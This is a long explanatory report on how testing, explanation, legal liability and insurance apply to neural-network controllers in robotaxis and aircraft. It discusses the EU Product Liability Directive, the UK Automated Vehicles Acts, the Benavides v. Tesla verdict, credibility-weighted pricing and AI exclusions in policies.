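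However, a driving test works only because examiners already know a great deal about people. If a learner drives for 40 minutes without a dangerous error, the rule used earlier for failure-free tests lets us say with 95% confidence only that such errors happen less than once every 13 minutes. Nobody would license a driver on that evidence alone. The rest of the evidence comes from experience with the millions of people who have passed similar tests, and from what people have in common, such as knowing that deep water is dangerous even if they have never met a flooded road.

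People also fail in familiar ways. They get tired, drunk, distracted or overconfident, which is why there are laws on alcohol limits, working hours and minimum ages. Networks may fail in ways that no such law covers. Few licensed drivers would miss a junction turn because they entered it 4 degrees off line, as some driving models did. A network's blind spot also affects every vehicle that runs the network, rather than one vehicle at a time as a person's does.

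Authorities also consider evidence other than behaviour. A pilot has to pass medical examinations, which can ground someone with epilepsy or heart disease who has never made a mistake in the air.

Engineers can run the same frozen network through millions of simulated scenes, so a regulator who relies on behaviour can require far more testing than a driving examiner does. That may be enough where realistic tests can confirm the permitted failure rate. Tests cannot confirm the rate required for catastrophic failures in airliners, so the regulator needs some other reason for confidence, but has no knowledge of networks equivalent to what examiners know about people.

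### What explanation can add

Explanations can speed up the search for faults. An attribution map of one of the taxiing network's failures might have pointed to the aircraft's shadow sooner than plotting thousands of runs did, but someone would have had to find a failing image first.

Explanations can also reduce the number of tests. In the earlier example of ten scene features with five bands each, an analysis showing that the network responds to only four of the features would cut the combinations from 9.8 million to 625. But if the analysis missed a fifth feature that mattered, engineers would leave out the tests that could have revealed the mistake.

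Explaining a network's decision is easier after an accident, because investigators know which inputs to examine. They can replay the recording through the same frozen network, then erase one object at a time and see whether the planned path changes. Manalu and colleagues made such edits for more than 400 objects that driving models had named in their reasoning, removing the objects' shadows and reflections too. No human witness can repeat a decision in this way. The recording can also help distinguish a sensor fault from an error by the network or the crew. EASA notes that official safety investigations are meant to prevent accidents, not to assign blame, but a court deciding responsibility would need much the same evidence.

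None of these methods can yet guarantee how a network will behave on new inputs. An attribution map applies to a single image, and a stated reason to a single decision. Analysis of internal features could in principle go further, because it describes the network itself. But nobody has produced a complete account of a large network, and analysts using data collected on clear days may never find a feature that matters only in fog. EASA therefore treats explanation as an addition to learning assurance, not a substitute.

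## Who is legally liable when a learned controller causes harm

Courts decide who has to pay for harm caused by a learned controller under rules that mostly predate software. These rules often depend on what someone could have foreseen or designed differently, so liability may remain unsettled even after investigators find out exactly what the controller did before an accident.

Suppose a street seller crosses a road at dusk carrying a bunch of balloons so large that it hides her head and chest. A robotaxi's network classifies the shape as loose balloons, so the car does not brake, hits her and breaks her leg. The training data contained no such scene, and nobody at the company had thought of one.

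### Three grounds for a claim

The seller could claim negligence, meaning that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under it, a company is careless if it omits a precaution when

cost of the precaution < probability of the accident × harm.

Suppose testing the network on people carrying balloons would have cost $100,000, and the fleet had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $5 million injury in this way. The expected harm is $5,000, so skipping the test was reasonable. But the company knows its cars will meet many strange situations, even if it cannot list them. If a thousand of them carry the same risk, the total expected harm is $5 million. A general precaution that halves that harm, such as slowing for any large object in the road however the network classifies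 it, is worth up to $2.5 million. The claim may therefore depend on whether the company had to foresee the balloons or only that something would confuse the network.

She could also claim that the car was defective, which concerns the product's safety rather than the company's care. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) describes two tests that Florida courts use for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it.

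The second test is hard to apply to a network, because nobody can identify which weight should have been different. The seller's expert could show that a retrained network brakes for people with balloons, but the company could reply that retraining made it worse at something else. Florida law also judges a design by what was known when the product was made. The seller would have a stronger case if she criticised the system around the network, for instance by arguing that a laser scanner would have detected her legs.

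Either claim may fail for lack of evidence, since the company holds the recordings, the test results and the network. If experts would cost $500,000 and she could recover only $200,000, few lawyers would take the case.

Strict liability in its fullest form avoids most of these problems. The injured seller would have to prove only that the car caused her injury, not that anyone was careless or that the car was defective. American courts traditionally reserve this rule for unusually dangerous activities such as blasting, while German law applies a version of it to the keeper of a car. Lawyers also call product liability "strict" because the claimant does not have to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove a defect.

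### The new European rules

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), is meant to make defects easier to prove. It replaces a 1985 law and covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (corrected from 9 December in the original text).

The directive counts software as a product, whether it is installed in a car or runs in the cloud. A company that builds a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the seller could claim against a robotaxi company that has never sold a car. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or that people are entitled to expect.

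The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states in a recital, an introductory paragraph explaining the legislators' intentions, that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes. The passage mainly concerns systems that continue learning after sale. But under the same recital, people can legitimately expect designers to prevent hazardous behaviour, which would also help someone injured by a network that stopped learning before sale.

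The seller would first have to present enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court could then order the company to disclose relevant evidence in a form people can understand, while protecting trade secrets. She would normally have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the court must presume some of this in certain cases.

| What the seller establishes | What the court presumes |
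|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence as required | Defect |
| The car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries | Defect |
| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury | Defect |
| The car was defective, and the injury is typical of that defect | Causal link |
| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Defect, causal link or both |

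The last row matters most for learned controllers. The recitals list machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty. A claimant must still show that a defect is likely, but she does not have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes proof hard. The company can rebut any of the presumptions. For example, it could replay the recording and show that no available system would have recognised her in time.

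Manufacturers also remain liable for faults that arise after sale from software they control, including updates, and for failing to supply an update needed for safety. A later, better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so companies have less reason to delay repairs for fear of appearing to admit a fault.

A company can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. Its own ignorance is not enough. In the balloon case, a test with a balloon seller in front of the car would have revealed the fault, so the balloon seller could argue that it was discoverable. The company could reply that a test nobody had reason to think of was not available. The directive's text does not settle this, but the defence should weaken after the first accident. If the company can still update its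 cars, it will find it hard to claim after a second such accident that the fault was undiscoverable.

Countries may restrict or exclude this defence. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetically engineered products. The law firm found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. Such delays matter because someone suing a private company normally has to rely on national law, not the directive itself.

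In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims depend on fault, such as claims against a business that carelessly operated an AI system made by someone else. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page, it would have let courts presume a causal link and order disclosure about high-risk systems. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

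In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while a leading centre-right member replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). That reply is incomplete because the AI Act regulates systems but gives injured people no right to damages. The balloon seller would lose little from the withdrawal, since she can sue the manufacturer under the product rules, but a company whose premises the car damaged would lose more, because those rules compensate only individuals.

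### The British scheme

In Britain, injured people can be compensated before any dispute about the network is settled. Under the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018*, the insurer must pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, even if the vehicle was only partly the cause. This covers people inside and outside the vehicle, and they do not have to prove carelessness or a defect.

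If the seller's injuries are worth £500,000 and she was 20% to blame for stepping out without looking, the insurer owes her £400,000. It can then recover that money from anyone else who was legally liable to her, such as the manufacturer. But 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK’s Automated Vehicles Act 2024* points out that the 2018 Act did not change the rules on when a manufacturer or driver is liable. The insurer therefore faces the same difficulty in proving a defect as she would have, though with more money and experience. If it fails, it bears the cost of the unforeseen situation.

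The insurer can limit what it pays an insured person who knowingly made prohibited changes to the software, or who failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay a third party in full, but may be able to recover the money from the person at fault. The insurer owes nothing to the person in charge of the car if their own negligence in letting it drive itself was the sole cause of the accident.

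The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 deals separately with criminal responsibility and regulation. The person ready to take over, called the user-in-charge, is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The company named in the car's authorisation is responsible for that instead, and CMS expects it to be the manufacturer or developer in most cases (*Automated Vehicles Act 2024*). The user-in-charge must still take over when the car properly requests it, so a dispute may depend on whether they had enough warning.

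### *Benavides v. Tesla*

The best-known American verdict concerns a driver-assistance system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which can steer and control speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, both of whom had been standing beside the SUV.

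Angulo and Benavides's family argued that the car should have had three further features:

- a restriction preventing Autopilot from working on roads such as this one;
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention;
- automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.

They also said Tesla's warnings were inadequate. Tesla's supporters reply that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the assistance features, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

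In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million. That share included $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement, according to Electrek (2026).

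Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups, including an insurers' association, asked that court to reverse the judgment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia did the same, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) page still listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court appears not to have ruled since.

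Florida generally limits punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. Judge Bloom calculated the limit from the full $129 million, while the Chamber argues that only Tesla's share counts.

| If the appeal court… | Punitive damages | Tesla's total |
|---|---|---|
| Upholds the award | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Applies the limit to Tesla's share | $127.7 million | $170.3 million |
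| Removes punitive damages only | None | $42.6 million |
| Finds Tesla not liable | None | None |

The Chamber's objection about hindsight has some merit. Jurors know which accident happened, so a feature that might have prevented it can look more obvious to them than it did to engineers choosing among hundreds of precautions. Automatic braking for objects outside the lane could also cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. But the other two features were already on the market. Since 2017, Cadillac had sold a system that had a driver-facing camera and worked only on mapped motorways.

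The driver camera and the restriction on where Autopilot worked would have been safeguards around the controller, so the claimants could criticise their absence without explaining how the neural network worked. The same approach would suit a claim against a robotaxi company, but the blame would be divided differently because a robotaxi has no driver whose inattention could account for two-thirds of the harm.

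Volvo promised in 2015 to accept full liability for its cars in autonomous mode, and Mercedes-Benz later made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, which lets the driver look away in limited motorway conditions. The value of these promises depends on their conditions, because a manufacturer could still argue that the driver ignored a request to take over or that the system wasn't on.

### Whether approval protects a maker from suit

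In most cases, approval helps a manufacturer defend itself but does not prevent a claim. European courts must take safety requirements into account when deciding whether a product is defective. Breaking a relevant requirement creates a presumption that the product is defective, but complying does not create a presumption that it isn't. The manufacturer escapes liability only if the legal requirement itself caused the defect, as when a rule forces it to use an unsafe part. A general requirement to drive like a careful human would hardly ever cause a defect.

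American vehicle safety law expressly keeps manufacturers open to ordinary liability even when they comply with federal standards. In 2000 the Supreme Court nevertheless rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. In 2011 it allowed a claim over a lap-only seat belt, because giving manufacturers a choice of belt had not been an important aim of the regulators. Without a federal standard for driverless driving, a robotaxi maker has little basis for arguing that federal regulation bars a claim.

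Formal approval can give more protection in other fields. The Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that approval through the FDA's strictest process for medical devices blocks many state-law claims. But a federal appeals court held in 2016 that FAA approval of an aircraft engine design did not by itself block a claim that the design was defective.

Complying with industry standards may protect manufacturers better against punitive damages than against compensatory damages. The Chamber cites Florida decisions that refused punitive damages against manufacturers that met industry standards, including a 2025 state appeal decision over another Autopilot crash. Whether the Eleventh Circuit follows that decision will affect most of the damages in *Benavides*.

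The documents that support approval can also help a claimant. If a safety case lists an unresolved hazard that later injures someone, her lawyers can use the document to show that the company foresaw the risk. That should encourage companies to fix hazards. It might also tempt them to write fewer down, though Britain's penalties for withholding safety information should discourage this.

### What liability can do that advance approval cannot

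Supporters of liability see an advantage in judging a system after an accident. A regulator has to decide what to test before every hazard is known, whereas a court can make the company pay for harm that nobody predicted. This gives the company a reason to look for unknown hazards as well as to pass the required tests.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell set out conditions that favour either liability or regulation. The first is that liability works better when the company knows more about the risk than the regulator does, because the company can compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. A robotaxi company usually knows far more than a regulator about its software and near misses. But both may be unaware of a new hazard, and a company cannot respond precisely to a risk it cannot estimate.

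The second condition is that the company can pay. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a one in 1,000 yearly chance of causing a $500 million disaster. The expected harm is $500,000 a year, but the start-up can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $50,000. It has no financial reason to spend $200,000 a year on a precaution that would remove the risk, although society would gain $300,000. Advance approval, or compulsory insurance with enough cover, can correct this. The problem is worst for the rare catastrophes that testing also cannot rule out.

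Shavell's third condition is whether the company is likely to face a suit. If only a quarter of injured people sue successfully, the company pays for about a quarter of the harm it causes. Most of the usual obstacles to suing are smaller after a serious robotaxi crash, since the company is easy to identify and the car records what happened. Claims are much less likely when a stalled fleet delays thousands of drivers by ten minutes each, or when a car causes a crash without touching anyone.

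Shavell also compared administrative costs, since courts spend money mainly after harm occurs, while a regulator has to examine every system, including the safe ones. He concluded that liability and regulation usually work best together. For learned controllers, that suggests using approval to exclude systems that could cause losses nobody can repay, and liability to give companies a reason to reduce hazards that approval missed. For airliners, liability is a poor substitute for approval because compensation cannot undo passengers' deaths.

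### Whether liability has changed what companies deploy

The Chamber calls the Tesla verdict an "innovation tax" and warns that manufacturers will abandon safety features to avoid lawsuits. Its reasoning is plausible, since Tesla might have faced no claim about Autopilot if it had sold the car without it. But the brief gives no data on features withdrawn or delayed, and the Chamber represents businesses that would benefit from smaller verdicts. The European legislators predicted the opposite, that clearer liability would encourage companies and consumers to adopt AI, but that is also conjecture so far.

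Other industries offer better evidence, though it is mixed. American manufacturers shipped about 17,800 general aviation planes in 1978 but only 928 in 1994, and blamed much of the fall on lawsuits. Congress then barred most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old. Cessna resumed producing small piston aircraft, and total shipments rose to about 2,800 in 2000. Liability probably contributed to the decline, but so did fuel prices, recessions and a large supply of used aircraft, and the recovery came during an economic boom.

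Viscusi and Moore found in 1993 that American companies facing moderate liability costs did more research on their products, while those facing very high costs did less. Galasso and Luo later found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply after lawsuits made suppliers of the plastics used in them wary, even though implants were a small part of the suppliers' business. Camera or chip makers could likewise refuse to supply driverless cars if a small market exposed them to very large claims, but there is no good evidence that this has happened.

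Regulators and investors have had a more visible effect on driverless cars than damages have. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its car dragged, while General Motors had put more than $10 billion into the company. Cruise's service ended far more because it lost its permits and because competing required so much time and money. Waymo has continued to expand under ordinary American liability law. These two cases don't show what would have happened under different rules, but they give little support to the claim that compensation for individual crashes decides whether a large company deploys its cars.

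## How insurers price, cover or exclude the risk

Waymo's parent company can afford to pay for individual crashes itself. Smaller makers, fleet operators and car owners usually need insurance, and the law often requires it. PYMNTS's *Insurers Price Robots by the Day, Robotaxis by the Mile* (2026) reports that 38 US states regulate liability insurance for self-driving vehicles, with minimums ranging from $750,000 in Arkansas to $5 million in California. Insurers therefore have to price a learned controller's mistakes or decline to cover them, often before the controller has much of a record.

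### From past losses to a premium

An insurer starts with how often claims occur and how much they cost. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 3 property-damage claims and 1 injury claim per million miles, costing $6,000 and $30,000 on average. The expected losses are

3 × $6,000 + 1 × $30,000 = $48,000 per million miles,

or 4.8 cents a mile. A person who drives 12,000 miles a year should cost the insurer $576 in claims. If expenses and profit take 30% of the premium, the insurer charges 576 / 0.7 = $823.

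This works because there are millions of human drivers and they change little from year to year. A new driverless fleet has few miles, and a clean record may be luck. Actuaries then use credibility weighting, which blends the fleet's own record with that of a comparison class:

estimated rate = Z × own rate + (1 − Z) × class rate, where Z = n / (n + k).

Here n is the distance the fleet has driven, and k is the distance at which the two rates get equal weight. Actuaries calculate k by dividing the variation due to chance by the variation in true risk between class members. If the class averages 3 claims per million miles and its members' true rates typically differ from that by about 0.4 (a variance of 0.15), k is 3 / 0.15 = 20 million miles.

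Suppose a new operator has had 5 property-damage claims in 5 million miles, or 1 per million. Z is 5 / 25 = 0.2, so the estimate is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6 claims per million miles. After 60 million miles at the same rate, Z is 0.75 and the estimate falls to 1.5.

For a young operator, the choice of comparison class matters more than its own record. If the insurer compares the new fleet with other driverless fleets that average 0.4 claims per million miles, the first estimate is 0.52 instead of 2.6, assuming the same k, and the premium would fall by four-fifths. But the insurer has no formula for deciding whether an unfamiliar network is more like Waymo's or Cruise's.

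*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) applies its method to 648 crashes that Waymo reported between June 2025 and April 2026.

| | Estimated miles (millions) | Crashes per million miles | Weight on own record | Blended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 46.6 | 2.90 | 0.46 | 4.37 |
| San Francisco | 36.4 | 6.98 | 0.39 | 6.14 |
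| Los Angeles | 25.7 | 7.23 | 0.32 | 6.11 |
| Austin | 7.3 | 10.15 | 0.12 | 6.12 |

The weights imply a k of about 56 million miles, so each city's own record still gets less than half the weight in its estimate. These figures include every reported crash, regardless of fault, and are more than ten times the rate of liability claims.

The method also assumes the risk stays the same, but each software release may change it immediately. An insurer could allow for this by discounting older miles. If the operator with 60 million miles had driven them all before its latest release, and the insurer counted each as a third of a mile, Z would drop from 0.75 to 0.5. The right discount is hard to estimate from public data because about 99% of the reports that Jang used carry the same version label.

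Predicting the rate in a new city is harder still. For Boston, before any local driving, Jang gives a 95% range of 0.14 to 8.3 crashes per million miles. The central estimate of about 1.2 is lower than the rate in any city where Waymo had been driving, probably because the formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version. That effect multiplies the rate by about six for the version in nearly all the reports. Jang also tried giving more weight to cities that resemble the new one, but with four cities this did no better than weighting them equally. Simulations suggested that a test would need about twelve cities to show a benefit.

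### One fault in every car

Insurance is cheapest when losses are independent. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance a year of causing a $100,000 claim. It expects 10 claims, and even in the worst year out of 200 it should face only about 19. European rules require insurers to hold roughly enough capital to survive such a year.

Now suppose all the cars run the same software, and half the expected losses come from a shared fault. Each year there is a 1% chance that an update causes 500 claims before anyone stops it. The insurer still expects 10 claims a year, but the one-in-200 year now has about 505 claims.

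| | Independent losses | Shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | $1 million | $1 million |
| Losses in a one-in-200 year | $1.9 million | $50.5 million |
| Capital needed beyond expected losses | $0.9 million | $49.5 million |
| Yearly cost of that capital at 8% | $72,000 | $4 million |

Before expenses, the premium would rise from about $1,070 per car to about $4,960, although the average loss is the same. Covering more cars with the same software would not help, because the fault would affect those too.

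An insurer with plenty of other business needs less extra capital, since a bad software update doesn't make hailstorms or house fires more likely. It can also buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. Suppose a reinsurer agrees to cover losses from a single event beyond the first $5 million. It pays $45 million if the 500 crashes count as one event, but nothing if they count as 500 events, because each loss is far below the threshold. Contracts often define an event by time and place, which suits a storm better than a fault that appears in five cities over a month. A reinsurer that covers several insurers may also be exposed to the same software through all of them.

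Five hundred claims is a pessimistic figure, because an operator can withdraw a bad release quickly once it notices the problem. So far, shared faults have stopped or stranded robotaxis rather than injured people in large numbers. Aviation has had a much worse case with conventional software. The same flight control function contributed to two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the whole fleet in 2019. By January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion, mostly from compensating airlines and disrupted production.

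### What Waymo's insurance claims show

Claims are a better guide to fault than crash reports, because a liability insurer normally pays only when its customer was responsible. In 2024 Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared claims from 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same areas. According to Waymo (2024), the human baseline drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles. Waymo and Swiss Re also compared the driverless claims with those from newer cars that have modern driver assistance.

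| | Waymo's claims | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | Reduction against newer cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 9 | About 75 | 88% | 86% |
| Bodily injury | 2 | About 25 | 92% | 90% |

Because there were so few claims, the range of uncertainty is fairly wide, and the true reduction is probably between 77 and 95% for property damage and between 71 and 99% for injuries. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* criticised an earlier version of the study, based on 3.8 million miles, for estimating how far the insured people drove. The objection is fair, but that version's difference in property damage would disappear only if people had driven about four times as far as estimated.

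Late claims are a more serious problem, since injured people may claim years after a crash and two injury claims could become several. Waymo also took part in the study of its own cars. Neither company appears to have published a later claims comparison, although Waymo has now driven more than ten times as far. Jang was still using the 2024 figures in June 2026.

The study measures the number of claims but not their cost. Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) reports a leading underwriter's warning that fewer injuries may not reduce robotaxi losses in American courts. If injury claims fall by 90% but each costs ten times as much, the insurer's total payout stays the same. The $243 million Tesla verdict now under appeal is nearly 49 times California's minimum cover, though most of it is punitive damages, which some states do not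 allow insurance to pay.

### Half price when the software drives

In January 2026, Lemonade, an American online insurer, went further than most of the industry by halving its per-mile price for Teslas driving with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which steers the car while a human watches the road. The cover is the same whether the software or the human is driving. The offer started in Arizona and reached Oregon, Colorado, Indiana and Missouri by September. Lemonade uses data from the car to identify the miles the software drove, and accepts only cars with recent hardware and firmware (Recamara, 2026, *Lemonade expands Tesla FSD insurance to Colorado*).

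The total bill falls by less than half, because Lemonade also charges a base rate for when the car is parked. Suppose the base rate is $40 a month, and each mile costs 6 cents normally and 3 cents with the software. Someone who drives 1,000 miles a month, 600 of them with the software, pays 40 + 400 × 0.06 + 600 × 0.03 = $82 instead of $100.

Lemonade has given two accounts of the evidence behind its discount. Its website says the discount is based on Tesla's safety data, which it takes to show that the software is twice as safe as manual driving. Its managers told investors that the 50% figure came from data they had analysed themselves, according to *Why One Insurer Is Charging Half Price for Every Mile a Tesla* (Phillips, 2026). Outsiders cannot check either account. Two US senators have asked NHTSA to examine Tesla's published crash statistics (*Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full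 Self-Driving' Safety Data*, Claims Journal, 2026), and European regulators, under pressure from Tesla, have kept their safety data on the system secret (*Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes, 2026).

Even good data might not show that the software is safer. Suppose claims occur twice per million miles on motorways and six times on city streets, whoever drives. If people use the software for miles that are 90% motorway, and their manual driving is only 30% motorway, the rates are

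software: 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.4
manual: 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8.

Miles driven with the software look twice as safe, although the software makes no difference to safety. Lemonade could still halve the price of those miles without losing money, because an insurer only needs to know which miles cost less to insure. A regulator has to know why those miles cost less before allowing the software onto new roads. The discount also applies to software that a person supervises, so it is weak evidence of how the software would drive alone.

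Lemonade has a commercial reason to offer a generous discount, since it says about 70% more potential customers buy this policy than a comparable one without the discount. Tesla's insurance business offers at most 10% off for using the software, according to Electrek. NAMIC, an association of American mutual insurers, wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses, and on repair costs, before insurers price automated miles differently (Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*).

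### Exclusions for AI

Some insurers offer discounts for software, while others are excluding AI from their policies. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, made available three AI exclusions that insurers can choose to use. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has its own broader exclusion.

| Wording | Type of policy | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
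| CG 40 47 | General business liability | Injury, property damage, and harms such as defamation, arising from generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | General business liability | Only harms such as defamation arising from generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Product liability | Injury and property damage arising from generative AI |
| Berkley | Directors' liability, professional errors and fiduciary liability | Claims over any use, deployment or development of AI |

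General liability policies normally exclude accidents involving the policyholder's own cars and aircraft, which need separate insurance. The Verisk forms therefore matter less to a robotaxi operator than to a factory with robots or a company that supplies camera software to carmakers.

Whether the forms apply to a learned controller depends on their definition of generative AI. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reproduces the definition, which covers a system that is trained on data and has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images or code. An insurer might argue that a steering angle is a response to a camera image. The policyholder could answer that every example in the definition is a kind of content, and that the insurer's reading would count nearly all machine learning as generative AI. American courts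 usually read unclear exclusions against the insurer, so a network that only estimates positions or steers is probably still covered.

These exclusions are much more likely to apply to driving models that write out their reasoning. Alpamayo 1.5 generates text before it plans a path, so it plainly fits the definition, and experiments show that the text can change the path. Cover could therefore depend on a design choice that has little to do with how safe the car is. No leading court case has yet settled how to read these exclusions, according to Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal.

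Berkley's wording would apply to any learned controller, but it is meant for policies that mostly cover financial claims. If a carmaker sued a software supplier over the cost of a recall, the supplier might have no cover, while an injured pedestrian's claim would normally fall under other policies. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* warns that insurers can leave a company with gaps in cover when they narrow several policies separately. It reports that insurers cite the opacity of AI systems, the difficulty of modelling losses and the danger of widespread harm. All three reasons apply to learned controllers at least as strongly as to chatbots.

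Nobody knows how widely insurers have adopted the Verisk forms. A founder of Testudo, a start-up selling replacement cover, predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but a Verisk vice president who helped write them told Insurance Journal that he did not know the number. McMullin expects rapid adoption, though she thinks some insurers will prefer to charge extra for the risk.

Specialist cover fills only part of the gap. Testudo's policy covers injuries and property damage caused by relying on AI outputs, but it is for businesses that use other companies' generative AI. Testudo does not yet insure developers, or firms that modify a model for a specific purpose, so most makers of learned controllers could not buy the policy. The reinsurer Munich Re has for several years sold cover that pays if a model's error rate exceeds an agreed level, which suits frequent, measurable errors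 better than a rare catastrophe. The Japanese insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido planned to start selling a robot policy in November 2026 that covers repairs, injuries to others and the wages of replacement workers. PYMNTS puts the premiums about 20% above those of conventional industrial cover.

### Whether insurers can act as regulators

Insurers have improved safety before. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before insuring them, and American fire insurers supported the testing laboratory that became UL, whose name is on the UL 4600 standard for driverless vehicles. Boiler inspectors knew from many earlier explosions which cracks and valves to check, but nobody can inspect a neural network's weights in that way.

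In aviation, insurance mainly reinforces official approval. Aircraft policies commonly require a valid airworthiness certificate and compliance with the authorities' safety orders, and some American courts have let insurers refuse a claim because the certificate had lapsed, even when the lapse had nothing to do with the crash. Airlines in Europe and the United States must have liability insurance to fly. An airline that installed an unapproved learned controller would therefore risk losing its cover as well as its permission to fly. Underwriters do insure experimental aircraft on special terms, but there is little public information about what they would require for a learned controller.

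There is also little sign that insurers demand their own tests of how these systems handle new conditions. Lemonade exerts mild control through hardware and firmware requirements, and its models factor in the software version (Claims Journal, 2026). Testudo, by contrast, advertises that its policy involves no invasive or time-consuming audits. Insurers also have limited reason to build expertise. The actuarial firm Milliman expects cars that can drive without human supervision to make up less than 3% of insured American vehicles by 2035 (Cueto, 2026, *Carriers urged to match AV spending to adoption*).

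An insurer has some advantages over an authority. It loses money if it is wrong, can raise the price each year, and may see claims from several competing makers. But it learns of a hazard from claims only after the hazard has caused harm, so claims give no warning of conditions that nobody has encountered. The insurer also has no incentive to prevent losses above the policy limit, just as a small company has none to prevent losses beyond what it can pay. An authority therefore has more reason to be careful about rare catastrophes, even if it knows no more about them than the insurer does.

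Insurers have threatened whole industries by refusing or limiting cover. In the 1950s, private insurers offered American nuclear plants about $60 million of cover per reactor, which companies considered too little to justify building, so Congress added up to $500 million of public money in 1957. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers gave airlines a week's notice that they would withdraw most cover for damage to others from terrorism and war, and governments provided guarantees to keep airlines flying. In both cases the losses were potentially enormous and hard to estimate, as they would be for a fault shared by many airliners. The lack of cover stopped neither industry for long, because governments decided that both should continue and took on part of the risk.

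The clearest example of insurers enabling the use of a learned controller is Allianz Partners' agreement to provide fleet and product liability cover for Waymo's launches in London and Munich. Without that agreement, Waymo might still have found another insurer or carried more of the risk itself. Start-ups have fewer alternatives, so exclusions and high capital costs are more likely to stop small companies than large ones. There is no well-documented case of a learned controller being kept out of use only because nobody would insure it. Such cases would be hard to find, since insurers seldom publish the applications they refuse or the conditions they attach to those they accept.
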